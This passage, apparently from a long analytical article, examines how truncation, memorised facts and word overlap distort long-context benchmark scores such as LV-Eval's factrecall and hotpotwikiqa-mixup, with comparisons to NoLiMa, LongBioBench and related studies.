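A coarse grid of needle depths can make the problem worse. *HeadMem* (2026), a paper about storing what a model has read in a compact form, places needles at depths of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. Its full-text baseline cuts the middle of the text to fit the window, and the needle remains in exactly 80 percent of the samples. The cut probably removes every needle at 50 percent and none of the others. A text just 2 percent longer than the window could have this effect. The model would see about 98 percent of the text, but the highest possible score would be 80, and the middle row of the grid would show complete failure. Factrecall avoids this problem by using 200 positions.

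### Questions that need two passages

A two-hop question is harder to answer from a truncated text because both of the passages it needs must remain. If a share s of the text is kept and the passages are placed independently, the chance that both remain is s². For ChatGLM3-6B, that chance is 25 percent at 64k, 6.3 percent at 128k and 1.6 percent at 256k. For a question that needs k separate passages, the chance is sᵏ.

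In LV-Eval, this applies best to hotpotwikiqa-mixup and dureader-mixup, where the supporting documents are scattered through the text. In the other multi-hop datasets, the evidence for a question stays together, so it is more likely to be kept or lost as a whole.

ChatGLM3-6B's scores on hotpotwikiqa-mixup fall much less than the square predicts. The predictions below are calculated from its 16k score. Two of them also account for the model's score of 4.96 on these questions when it is given no text.

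| hotpotwikiqa-mixup | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 17.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Predicted if both passages are needed | 17.0 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Same, with 4.96 for unseen evidence | 17.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Predicted if one passage is enough, with 4.96 for unseen evidence | 17.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The points the model gets without the text explain most of the mismatch and make up about three quarters of its score at 256k. The remaining difference is small, since one fully correct answer out of 124 adds 0.8 points, but at 128k and 256k the scores are closer to the one-passage prediction than to the two-passage prediction.

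Perhaps some of the questions can be answered without both passages. One question, for example, asks when the director of *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. If the director's biography survives and the passage about the film doesn't, the model can't confirm that this is the right director. But truncation has removed seven eighths of the text, including many of the wrong answers, so there may be few other directors left whose dates of death the model could give.

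On dureader-mixup, the score falls less up to 128k, from 24.0 to 17.9, but drops to 8.7 at 256k. Answers on this dataset get credit for partial overlap with long reference answers, so a model can get some points without having seen all the evidence.

BABILong's statements are spread so widely that when 75, 50 and 25 percent of the text remained, only 7.9, 2.1 and 0.8 percent of Arjmandi's texts, respectively, still contained all of them. The scores fell much less because a question doesn't depend on every statement. Predicting a score would require knowing how many passages each question needs, which the label "multi-hop" doesn't specify.

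### An early drop that depends on the language

Yuan and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B's average drops sharply after 64k, although its window is 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same window size, drops sharply only after 128k. The earlier drop could mean that Llama-3.1-70B can't use the second half of its window.

But 128,000 English words are about 171,000 tokens, so only about 75 percent of an English text fits at 128k, and about 38 percent at 256k. Chinese texts may well fit at 128k, because LV-Eval counts them in characters. The paper doesn't give separate averages for the two languages, so those below are calculated from its scores for the individual datasets.

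| Average over datasets in one language | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, English | 42.9 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 32.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, English | 44.8 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Chinese | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chinese | 29.2 | 27.9 | 23.9 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

In English, the two models' scores fall by almost the same proportion. At 128k, Qwen2.5-72B keeps 82 percent of its 64k score and Llama-3.1-70B keeps 79 percent, both close to the visible share of 75 percent. At 256k, each keeps 51 percent, which is more than the visible share. The factrecall-en texts are probably shorter than their label at this level too, and the models may get some points without the evidence.

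Qwen2.5-72B's Chinese score hardly changes between 64k and 128k, as one would expect if 128,000 Chinese characters fit into its window and 128,000 English words don't.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B therefore differ on the Chinese datasets, and truncation can't explain the difference. On cmrc-mixup, a reading-comprehension dataset, Llama-3.1-70B falls from 50.7 at 64k to 5.3 at 128k. Truncation could cause this drop only if the model received about a tenth of the text, which would require nearly ten tokens per character. The questions don't explain the drop either, because Qwen2.5-72B scores 35.4 on the same dataset at both lengths.

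This dataset alone accounts for more than a third of the drop in Llama-3.1-70B's overall average between 64k and 128k. The cause isn't clear from the scores alone. The model may be poor at reading very long Chinese texts, or Yuan and colleagues may have run it incorrectly. Its English results, however, are no evidence that it fails before its context window is full.

### Falls in texts that fit the window

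Llama3-8B-1M received every text in full. Even at the lowest rate in Google's range, the longest text in LV-Eval would have about 646,000 tokens, well below the model's limit of 1,048,000.

*Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average 256k text has about 1.35 million tokens, which would exceed even this model's window. The paper's figures for LV-Eval are probably counts of characters, at a little over five per word, because they differ by at most 175 across three models that split text in different ways. For shorter datasets, the same three models' counts differ by 13 to 21 percent.

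Although nothing was cut, Llama3-8B-1M's scores fall steeply on loogle-SD-mixup, whose single-hop questions are about long English documents.

| loogle-SD-mixup (window in tokens) | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (128k) | 58.1 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-6B (200k) | 39.6 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 12.4 |
| Llama3-8B-1M (1,048k) | 39.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 18.8 | 8.4 |

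Qwen2.5-72B's score barely changes as long as the texts fit in its context window. It keeps 74 percent of its 64k score at 128k and 42 percent at 256k, close to the shares of the text that fit (75 and 38 percent). Llama3-8B-1M loses more than a quarter of its score by 64k and almost four fifths by 256k, even though its window holds the full texts. A larger window would therefore have helped only Qwen2.5-72B.

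Yi-6B shows both effects. Its window of 200,000 tokens should hold an English text at 128k, yet its score has already fallen by 35 percent at that length. The score then halves between 128k and 256k, where only about 59 percent of the text fits in the window. The missing text would account for most of this second drop.

Llama3-8B-1M's score on factrecall-en rose from 68.0 at 16k to 78.8 at 128k, then fell to 58.0 at 256k. Between 16k and 128k, its score on loogle-SD-mixup fell by half, so a tester who used only factrecall-en up to 128k would have wrongly concluded that longer texts do the model no harm.

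The datasets differ in what surrounds the evidence. In factrecall-en, the evidence is a short biography placed in an old novel. In loogle-SD-mixup, the questions come from LooGLE documents, which average about 21,000 words, so a 16k text may contain little more than the document with the answer, while a 256k text has room for about a dozen documents. Scores may fall because of the length itself or because of the other documents, and LV-Eval increases both at once.

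The needle test can also reveal a loss that truncation doesn't explain. BlueLM-7B, an open model with a 32,000-token window, drops from 58.5 on factrecall-en at 16k to 32.2 at 32k. ChatGLM3-6B has a window of the same size and still scores 89 at 32k, so nearly all the needles should have fit in BlueLM-7B's window too. At 64k, 128k and 256k, BlueLM-7B scores 15.5, 9 and 5, roughly in line with the share of the text that fits in its window.

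Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) retested Llama3-8B-1M in *From 128K to 4M*. They had it find a random number in meaningless text, at 40 lengths and ten depths, and it passed at up to a million tokens. On LV-Eval, it averaged 14.1 over the levels up to 128k and 13.5 over all five levels. Llama-3.1-8B made errors in the number test within its window of 128,000 tokens, but its corresponding LV-Eval averages were higher, at 26.6 and 23.3. Xu and colleagues suspect that the developers of Llama3-8B-1M tuned it too closely to artificial tasks.

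They also extended Llama-3.1-8B to windows of one, two and four million tokens, which gives a rough idea of how much a larger window helps. If their two averages weight each level equally, the 256k score is five times the average over all levels minus four times the average up to 128k, or about 10 for the original model and 23 to 24 for the extended ones. Up to 128k, the extended models were only 1.5 to 3.5 points ahead. The gain was therefore largest at 256k, where the original window was much too small, though the extra training may have contributed.

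Scores usually fall somewhat even when a model has a large context window. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives LV-Eval scores for two models that accept a million tokens. Between 16k and 256k, Qwen2.5-Turbo falls from 53.4 to 38.0 and GLM4-9B-Chat-1M from 46.4 to 37.0. The Qwen developers scored each answer by the share of keywords it contained, because they found that the original method marked too many correct answers as wrong. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those in the LV-Eval paper.

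A larger context window also doesn't guarantee a higher score. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was trained on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens but scored higher at every LV-Eval length than a 14-billion-parameter model built for contexts of a million tokens.

### Choosing what to cut

If truncation causes much of the fall, a model with a small window should do better when the text it receives is chosen for relevance. Sheng and colleagues tried this on the English datasets of LV-Eval. They split each text between neighbouring sentences that had little in common, making chunks of up to about 512 tokens. A small classifier then estimated whether each chunk could answer the question. The model received the highest-scoring chunks in their original order, up to 7,500 tokens for Llama-3-8B, which has a window of 8,000.

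This method also truncates the input, but what it keeps depends on the question. With it, Llama-3-8B's score at 16k rises from 21.3 to 45.1 on loogle-SD-mixup and from 15.5 to 29.9 on factrecall-en. Sheng and colleagues also report that the method's average over three single-hop datasets hardly falls between 16k and 256k, while the plain model's average falls steeply. The window is the same size for both, so the flatter curve must come from a better choice of what goes into it. They don't describe how they shortened the input for the plain model, so it is uncertain how much of the input that model saw.

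Still, 29.9 is a low score for a test with a single needle. The two confusing facts resemble the question almost as much as the needle does, so the classifier probably keeps them. Wordy answers may also have lowered the score. Sheng and colleagues' score for the plain model, 15.5, is far above the 2.7 that Yuan and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the same level, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring differed.

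Mistral-7B scores 2.3 on factrecall-en by itself and 6.6 with the selected chunks, but 31.4 with LM-Infinite, a method that attends to the beginning of the text and the most recent part. If finding the needle were the main difficulty, selecting relevant chunks should have helped more.

Fang and colleagues used all eleven LV-Eval datasets at the 128k level. With full attention, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.3 on factrecall-en, although it found 98.6 percent of the needles in RULER's simplest test. The larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 88 on factrecall-en at 128k in the LV-Eval paper.

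The kind of truncation Yuan and colleagues used would still leave most of the needles visible at this level, so it can't explain a score of 5.3. Restricting the model to about 32,000 tokens raised its average over the eleven datasets from 3.6 to 5.3. Fang and colleagues suggest that attention becomes too thinly spread when the input has very many tokens.

The unit of length may also matter here. RULER's texts have 128,000 tokens, while LV-Eval's English texts at this level have about 171,000. If Fang and colleagues gave the model these texts uncut, they ran it well beyond the length it supports. In that case, the model scored lower on the full texts than it would have with most of the text removed.

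## Can a model answer without reading the text?

If a test asks about a fact that a language model learned during training, the model may answer correctly even when the needle is missing from the text. Testers can check for this by asking the questions without the text, which gives the model's closed-book score.

### LV-Eval's questions without their texts

Yuan and colleagues asked three models the 124 questions in hotpotwikiqa-mixup without giving them any text. They used the original names and phrases first, then the replaced ones.

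| Closed-book score on hotpotwikiqa-mixup | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 16.11 | 6.06 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 12.24 | 4.96 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.52 | 2.43 |

Replacement cut the closed-book scores of Yi-6B and ChatGLM3-6B by about 60 percent. Some of the remaining points may come from lucky guesses, for example on questions with only two possible answers. The annotators made only 232 replacements for the 124 questions, so they may also have left some original facts unchanged.

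With the text, the original names and no confusing facts, Yi-6B scored 30.7 at 16k, 17.6 at 32k, 10.4 at 64k and 8.5 at 256k. From 64k upward, it would have done better with no text. It could have got all 8.5 points at 256k from memory, so that score is not evidence that it retrieved any facts from the 256,000 words. A long text can evidently also stop a model from giving answers it knows, so a model may score lower with the text than without it.

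Memory makes the fall in ChatGLM3-6B's score look proportionally smaller. Without confusing facts, the score falls from 28.5 at 16k to 10.7 at 256k with the original names, and from 21.3 to 6.1 with the replaced ones. Replacing the names lowers the score by 7.2 points at 16k, almost exactly as much as when the model answers without the text. At 256k it lowers the score by only 4.6 points, but that is 43 percent of the score with the original names, compared with 25 percent at 16k.

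### When memory hides the fall

In factrecall, memory can hide the fall completely. The table shows scores without confusing facts. With the original names, the right answer is Einstein.

| Model and dataset | Names | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, factrecall-en | Original | 65.48 | 71.43 | 64.03 | 64.26 | 85.75 |
| LongChat-7B, factrecall-en | Replaced | 42.25 | 29.80 | 11.06 | 8.86 | 7.00 |
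| Yi-6B, factrecall-zh | Original | 30.40 | 30.15 | 29.60 | 29.21 | 28.71 |
| Yi-6B, factrecall-zh | Replaced | 29.72 | 22.63 | 17.92 | 8.02 | 3.07 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, factrecall-zh | Original | 63.19 | 68.33 | 67.26 | 63.04 | 58.23 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, factrecall-zh | Replaced | 91.83 | 78.00 | 41.00 | 17.17 | 8.50 |

LongChat-7B has a 32,000-token window, so at 256k it receives only about 12.5 percent of the text. Yet with the original names it scores 85.75, more than at any shorter length. Reading could account for at most 12.5 of those points. The other 73.25 must come from the 87.5 percent of cases in which the text it received did not contain the answer, so it averaged at least 84 percent on those. When Beethoven's name replaces Einstein's, it scores 7.0.

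A tester using the original names would conclude that LongChat-7B improves by 31 percent between 16k and 256k, but its score falls by 83 percent over the same range when the names are replaced.

It is unclear why the score jumps at 256k. At 64k, 128k and 256k, the model receives about the same amount of text, and the needle is present in a half, a quarter and an eighth of cases. Let a be the average score when the needle is present and b the average when it is missing. The scores at 64k and 128k give

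a/2 + b/2 = 64.03 and a/4 + 3b/4 = 64.26,

so a is about 63.6 and b about 64.5. The presence of the needle hardly mattered, and the predicted score at 256k is about 64.4, far below 85.75. Perhaps the model more often gave just the name at 256k instead of a full sentence, which would raise its word-overlap score. Because all 200 trials ask the same question, a small change in phrasing could affect most of them at once.

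Yi-6B's Chinese scores with and without the original names are within a point of each other at 16k, but at 256k the score with the original names is nine times as high. The longest texts may not fit in the model's window of 200,000 tokens, yet its scores with the original names show almost no effect of length.

ChatGLM3-6B can presumably recall facts about Einstein in both English and Chinese, but it seems to rely on memory only in Chinese, since replacing the name made no difference in English. A closed-book score therefore measures what a model can answer from memory, but the model may not give those answers when it is given a text.

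Replacement also raised ChatGLM3-6B's Chinese score at 16k from 63 to 92. Losing the help of memory cannot explain this increase. The model may have given Einstein's name in a longer form than the reference answer, which would have lowered its original score. The gap between the two versions therefore doesn't exactly measure how much memory contributes.

### Estimating how much comes from reading

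*LongBench* (2023), an earlier collection of long-text tasks, proposed subtracting a model's score without the text (its closed-book score) from its score with the text. The difference counts only the answers that the model didn't already know. But the model might have found some of the known answers in the text too. If it could have found all of them, its score from reading alone would have equaled its score with the text.

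A middle estimate assumes that knowing an answer and being able to find it are independent. Let r be the share of questions that the model can answer by reading. It then fails only on questions where both memory and reading fail:

1 − s = (1 − c)(1 − r), so r = (s − c) / (1 − c).

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide a rough check in *LastingBench*. They tested models with and without the text on HotpotQA, one of the two collections behind hotpotwikiqa-mixup. They then made two versions of the evidence that supported a different answer. For one version, a model picked a random alternative answer. For the other, it wrote several false passages, and the researchers used a perplexity-based measure to select the one that conflicted most with the model's knowledge.

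| HotpotQA, exact matches (percent) | Without text | With text | Subtraction | Formula | Random rewrite | Selected rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 69 | 28 | 47 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 71 | 32 | 52 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 | 65 | 38 | 52 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 60 | 34 | 46 | 41 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 60 | 23 | 37 | 43 | 33 |

For all five models, the formula comes closer than subtraction to the score on randomly rewritten text. GPT-4o answered 41 percent of the questions correctly without the text, but it could apparently have found many of those answers in the text as well. The comparison is approximate because Fang and colleagues rewrote only the 71 percent of HotpotQA items for which DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of memorisation.

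Eight of the ten models in this comparison scored lower on the selected rewrites than on the random ones. This suggests that a text is harder to use the more strongly it contradicts what the model learned in training.

Closed-book scores from different tests are not comparable. In *LongBench*, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 25.5 on HotpotQA and 28.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA without the text. On LV-Eval's hotpotwikiqa-mixup, which draws on both datasets, it scored 3.52 with the original names. The questions and prompts differ, and LV-Eval's keyword check gives no credit for many partial matches.

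### When the text contradicts the model's knowledge

Replacing a famous name does more than take away the help of memory, since memory now suggests a wrong answer.

When a model rejects an altered fact in the text and gives the real one, Yuan and colleagues blame poor instruction-following. There is a good case for this, because a user who asks about a revised price list needs the price in the document, even if the model learned an older one.

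However, LV-Eval is meant to measure how well a model uses a long text, and a low score on replaced text can understate retrieval. A model that rejects a statement as false must first have found it, and a person who read that Beethoven came up with E=mc² might also suspect an error.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested how much such contradictions affect models. They first found questions that a model answered consistently from memory. For example, it answered that a boulder from an asteroid caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible one that contradicted it (the gravity of Mars caused the grooves) or an implausible one (a dance party did). When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its memory. Contradictions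 made little difference when the task was only to copy the sentence containing the answer.

Changing the strength of the instructions raised or lowered accuracy, but the pattern across the three kinds of passage stayed the same. Poor instruction-following is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The copying results also suggest that models can find a statement and still fail to use it.

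Testers could identify errors that come from memory by counting answers that match the original fact, such as "Einstein", separately from other wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues print eleven factrecall answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all either Beckham or Beethoven. Every error in that small sample came from a confusing fact rather than from memory.

Models may also rely more on memory as the text gets longer. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) picked 300 questions for each model that it always answered the same way from memory. They gave the model a passage supporting either that answer or a different one, then added increasing amounts of irrelevant text. When the passage supported a different answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave the remembered answer more often as the text grew. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two kinds of passage reached 10 points.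 The models may have given the passage less weight in longer texts, or failed to find it and answered from memory.

### Is replaced text too easy to spot?

Whether a model answers from a false text or from memory depends partly on how the text was written. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) compares two ways of contradicting a model's memory. One swaps a name, for example replacing Washington, D.C. with London while the passage still mentions the Washington Monument. The other has a model write a coherent false passage. Models tended to answer from memory when only the name had changed, but they readily gave the false answer when the passage was coherent.

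*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this difference to reconcile two earlier results. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues that used swapped names, models answered from memory in 47 percent of cases. In a different study that used fluent false evidence, they followed the text in 96 percent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* gives better evidence that coherence matters because it compares the two conditions side by side.

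LV-Eval's replacements are more consistent than a simple swap, but its biography of Beethoven still includes E=mc² and the 1921 Nobel Prize. These details point to Einstein as clearly as the monument points to Washington, so a model could easily recognise the passage as false.

An odd passage might also be easier to find. A physicist called Beethoven may stand out more than one called Einstein, which would help explain why ChatGLM3-6B's Chinese score rose at 16k. Yi-6B's English score also rose at that length, from 36.9 to 41.8. But the way the two names were scored could have had the same effect, and Yuan and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the explanations.

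### Contamination by published tests

A model may know an answer because the fact is famous, or because its training data included the test itself, which is called contamination. A closed-book score doesn't distinguish between the two. Fang and colleagues tried to separate them by rewording questions without changing their meaning, since a model that knows a fact should be able to answer either version. When given the text, Qwen3-8B dropped from 83 to 50 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA after the rewording, which suggests that it had learned the original questions. But Phi-4 rose from 63 to 80 percent, so rewording alone can change a score a great deal.

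Newer models may have trained on LV-Eval's public data, and the replaced facts make this simple to check. A model that has never encountered LV-Eval should not name Ludwig Beethoven as the founder of modern physics. If a new model gives that answer without the text, its factrecall score is no longer evidence of retrieval.

### Newer safeguards

Ideally, a tester would switch off the model's memory without affecting its ability to read. Researchers have looked for attention heads, small components of a transformer, that use mainly memory or mainly the text. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. Testers therefore still have to change the questions or the documents.

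One solution is to use made-up subjects. *SynthWorlds* (2025) has two parallel sets of documents and tasks, one about real people and places and one about invented ones. A model's "knowledge advantage" is the difference between its scores on the two. With invented names, memory neither helps nor misleads the model, so this comparison is cleaner than one between Einstein and Beethoven.

Benchmarks can also use new or obscure material. Experts wrote the texts for *CL-bench* (2026) around new or little-known information. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 percent of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. The questions in *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) are about an agent's past work in particular copies of web applications. Although recent frontier models had knowledge of the public versions of the software, the best of them answered only 14.1 percent of the questions correctly without the record of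 that work. The models had instructions to answer "unknown" instead of guessing, which probably lowered their scores.

Guessing matters more in multiple-choice tests. Most models in *LongBench v2* (2024) scored 25 to 30 percent without the text, about what random guessing would give. The best model scored 57.7 percent with the text.

Developers can also remove questions that models can answer without the text. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write 11,584 questions about novels, then dropped every question that any of four strong models answered correctly without the book. After this and other filters, 1,124 questions remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models, yet it got 10.4 percent of the remaining questions right when tested again without the books, so one wrong answer evidently doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. With the full novels, it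 scored 79.6 percent, so memory can explain only a small part of that result.

*RECON* (2026) used a milder filter on its 1,604 questions and dropped 190 that several models had answered correctly without the documents. *RECON* notes that these models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions are biased downward, because the filter removed questions they had answered correctly. A new model may answer more of the remaining questions correctly without the documents, so testers need to measure its closed-book score separately.

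Testers can replace the whole test when it leaks if its documents are generated. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, filled a database with invented facts and used templates to produce documents from it. A different random seed gives new documents and questions, and the database supplies the right answers.

Roig also asked about people and things that the documents never mentioned, and about details they left out. At 32,000 tokens, the best of 35 open models made up an answer to 1.19 percent of these questions. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate among the models tested was nearly three times as high, and at 200,000, all 11 models tested made up answers more than 10 percent of the time. If truncation removes the needle, a model may therefore answer anyway, and its answer may well be right if the question is about someone as famous as Einstein.

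## Can a model find the answer by matching words?

A model that takes its answer from the text rather than from memory may still do little more than match words. If only one sentence in the text repeats a rare phrase from the question, the model can find that sentence without understanding it or the question. A sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings may also be easy to spot, whatever the question is.

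In factrecall, a model can find the needle by matching words or by noticing its topic. Six of the nine words in the question's phrase "widely acclaimed as the foundational figure of modern physics" appear again in the needle's "widely regarded as one of the founders of modern physics". The corresponding sentences about Beckham and Beverley share only four words with the question's phrase ("as", "the", "of" and "modern"), so "physics" alone is enough to identify the right sentence. The needle's topic also makes it stand out, because a novel about house painters is unlikely to mention modern physics anywhere else.

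A model can find the sentence that resembles the question by matching words, but that sentence begins with "He", so the model has to go back to the start of the biography for the name.

Matching words helps less in the Chinese version, where the needle and the passage about Beckham share the word for "founder". With the names replaced, ChatGLM3-6B's Chinese score at 16k fell from 91.8 to 0 when Yuan and colleagues added the confusing facts, while its English score fell by only 8.5 points. The Chinese score was still 81.6 with the confusing facts present when the scientist was called Einstein, so the model failed only when it had neither distinctive wording nor a familiar name to use. However, the Chinese and English versions differ in more than this one word.

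### Needles that share no words with the question

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the words that the question and the needle would share. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki. In the needle, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the only word it shares with the question is "to". To answer, the model has to use the fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki and infer that someone who lives next door has been to the city. On average, about 7 percent of the words in a NoLiMa question appear in its needle, compared with about 90 percent in Kamradt's test.

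The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs. Modarressi and colleagues built five haystacks from short book extracts and placed each needle at 26 depths in each, for 7,540 trials per length. They tested 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. For each model, they calculated a base score from texts of up to 1,000 tokens, then compared it with the scores on longer texts.

| Model (percent correct) | Base score | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | Share of base score kept at 32K |
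|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5 | 71.2 | 62.7 | 51.8 | 43.2 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 34 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their base score. Truncation can't be the cause, since the texts filled at most a quarter of each model's window. The high base scores show that the models could make the association when there was little other text.

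In the LV-Eval results, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.4 on factrecall-en at the 32k level. Those texts are probably about as long as the longest NoLiMa texts in the table, and they also contain confusing facts. The scoring differs and factrecall has only one question, but the 45-point gap between the model's factrecall and NoLiMa scores suggests that factrecall's wording helps it a great deal.

### Putting the shared words back

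A better comparison keeps the needle and changes only the question. Some NoLiMa questions require two associations, for example from the museum to its city and then from the city to the surrounding region. NoLiMa calls these questions "two-hop", but they would be single-hop in LV-Eval because all the evidence is in one sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 56 percent of the questions that require one association and 26 percent of those that require two.

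When Modarressi and colleagues asked the same model directly about the fact in the needle, such as who lives next to the museum, it answered almost every question correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. In another version, they kept the indirect question but listed some possible names, including the right one. The model still had to make the association, but it could now look for a name that was in the needle, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. Evidently the model could read the needle wherever it was, but had trouble finding it when the question shared no words with it.

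Scores fell further when Modarressi and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the question's key word but had nothing to do with any character. GPT-4o stayed above 85 percent of its base score up to 8,000 tokens without this sentence, but only up to 1,000 tokens with it.

Hong and colleagues object that NoLiMa doesn't test matching alone, because 72.4 percent of its pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. The base scores weaken this objection, since a model that gets 97 percent right in a short text must have nearly all the knowledge it needs. But the scores don't rule out that recalling the fact and finding the needle interfere with each other more in a long text.

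*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version of NoLiMa that could separate finding the evidence from reading it. The texts have between 10,000 and a million characters, and the model must cite the needle that supports its answer. A model that cites the right needle but gives the wrong name found the evidence and misread it, while one that cites something else never found it. Some texts also contain a second needle with an explicit fact that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it. The paper concludes that finding the evidence is the harder part.

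NoLiMa remains difficult for small open models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them on NoLiMa and QA-1, an ordinary question-answering task.

| Percent correct | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | Share of 4K score kept at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 47 |
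| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 88 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 13 |

The two tasks differ in more than shared words, so the table can't isolate the effect of word overlap. It shows that, over the same range of lengths, a model can lose a tenth of its score on one task and most of it on another. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model handles positions in the text, raises Qwen2.5-7B's score to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens and 29.1 at 32,000. These scores are higher than without the method at every length, but they still fall by about half.

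### Degrees of similarity

Real questions usually share some but not all of their words with the answer, so Hong and colleagues wrote needles that varied in how similar they were to the question. They used two haystacks, one of Paul Graham's essays and one of research papers, with one question for each. For the essays, they asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate.

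For each question, they wrote eight needles that answered it differently. They measured the similarity between needle and question with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related wording and meaning get similar lists. Averaged over five such models, the similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. A score of 1 would mean that the two lists point in the same direction. They also searched each haystack for passages that might answer the question, to make sure the needle was the only right answer.

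The experiment tested 18 models at eight text lengths, with the needle at 11 depths. In short texts, the stronger models did well even with the needles least similar to the question. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. Since each needle and question stayed the same at every length, a badly worded needle can't by itself explain the fall. The needle's depth made no notable difference.

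This evidence is weaker than NoLiMa's, but it covers more ordinary cases, because the needles don't depend on knowing where a museum is. However, there were only two questions, and an embedding model doesn't distinguish shared words from shared meaning. Needles with low similarity may also be vaguer, which might make them harder for a model to recognise among many other sentences.

### Needles that blend in

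*One Thousand and One Pairs*, a 2024 benchmark about novels, describes a weakness of needle tests, which is that the needle is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to the text around it. If the model notices the needle because it is out of place, a needle that fits its surroundings should be harder to find.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea by swapping needles between the essays and the papers. In the essays, models found needles about research papers significantly more easily than needles about writing. In the papers, models found both kinds about equally easily, although the two kinds differed more in their similarity to the haystack (0.654 and 0.394, against 0.529 and 0.368 in the essays). Hong and colleagues consider two topics too few for a general conclusion.

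Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each haystack, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled texts than on the coherent ones. A needle may stand out because of its topic, but these results give no sign that it stands out by interrupting an argument, which should have made it easier to find in coherent text. They don't know why coherent text is harder.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* and made the needle and the haystack from the same kind of text. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, fills the text with invented biographies. Each has six attributes, such as a birthdate and a hobby, and the model is asked for one attribute of one person. In the simplest version, every sentence gives the person's full name and follows the same pattern, so the needle looks like thousands of other sentences.

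To measure how much this matters, they put the same biographies into Graham's essays and ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on both versions. When the model had to find one attribute, it scored 7.9 percent lower when the surrounding text was other biographies than when it was essays. On harder tasks that required retrieving more, the difference grew to 28.3 and then 88.9 percent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models use the mismatch between needle and haystack as a shortcut. But replacing essays with biographies also adds many sentences that resemble the needle. A model could confuse any sentence about someone's hobby with the right one, and the essays contain no such sentences. The model may therefore have lost points because there were more near matches rather than because the text was more coherent. An experiment with a coherent text about people that mentions no other hobbies or birthdates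 could separate these two explanations.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. InternLM3-8B, ProLong-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were most accurate when the answer was a birthdate. Some models were better at calculating the difference between two people's ages than at retrieving two attributes, though retrieval should be easier. Tests that hide a number, as those that followed Kamradt's often do, may therefore overstate how well these models find facts in words.

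### From finding a fact to using it

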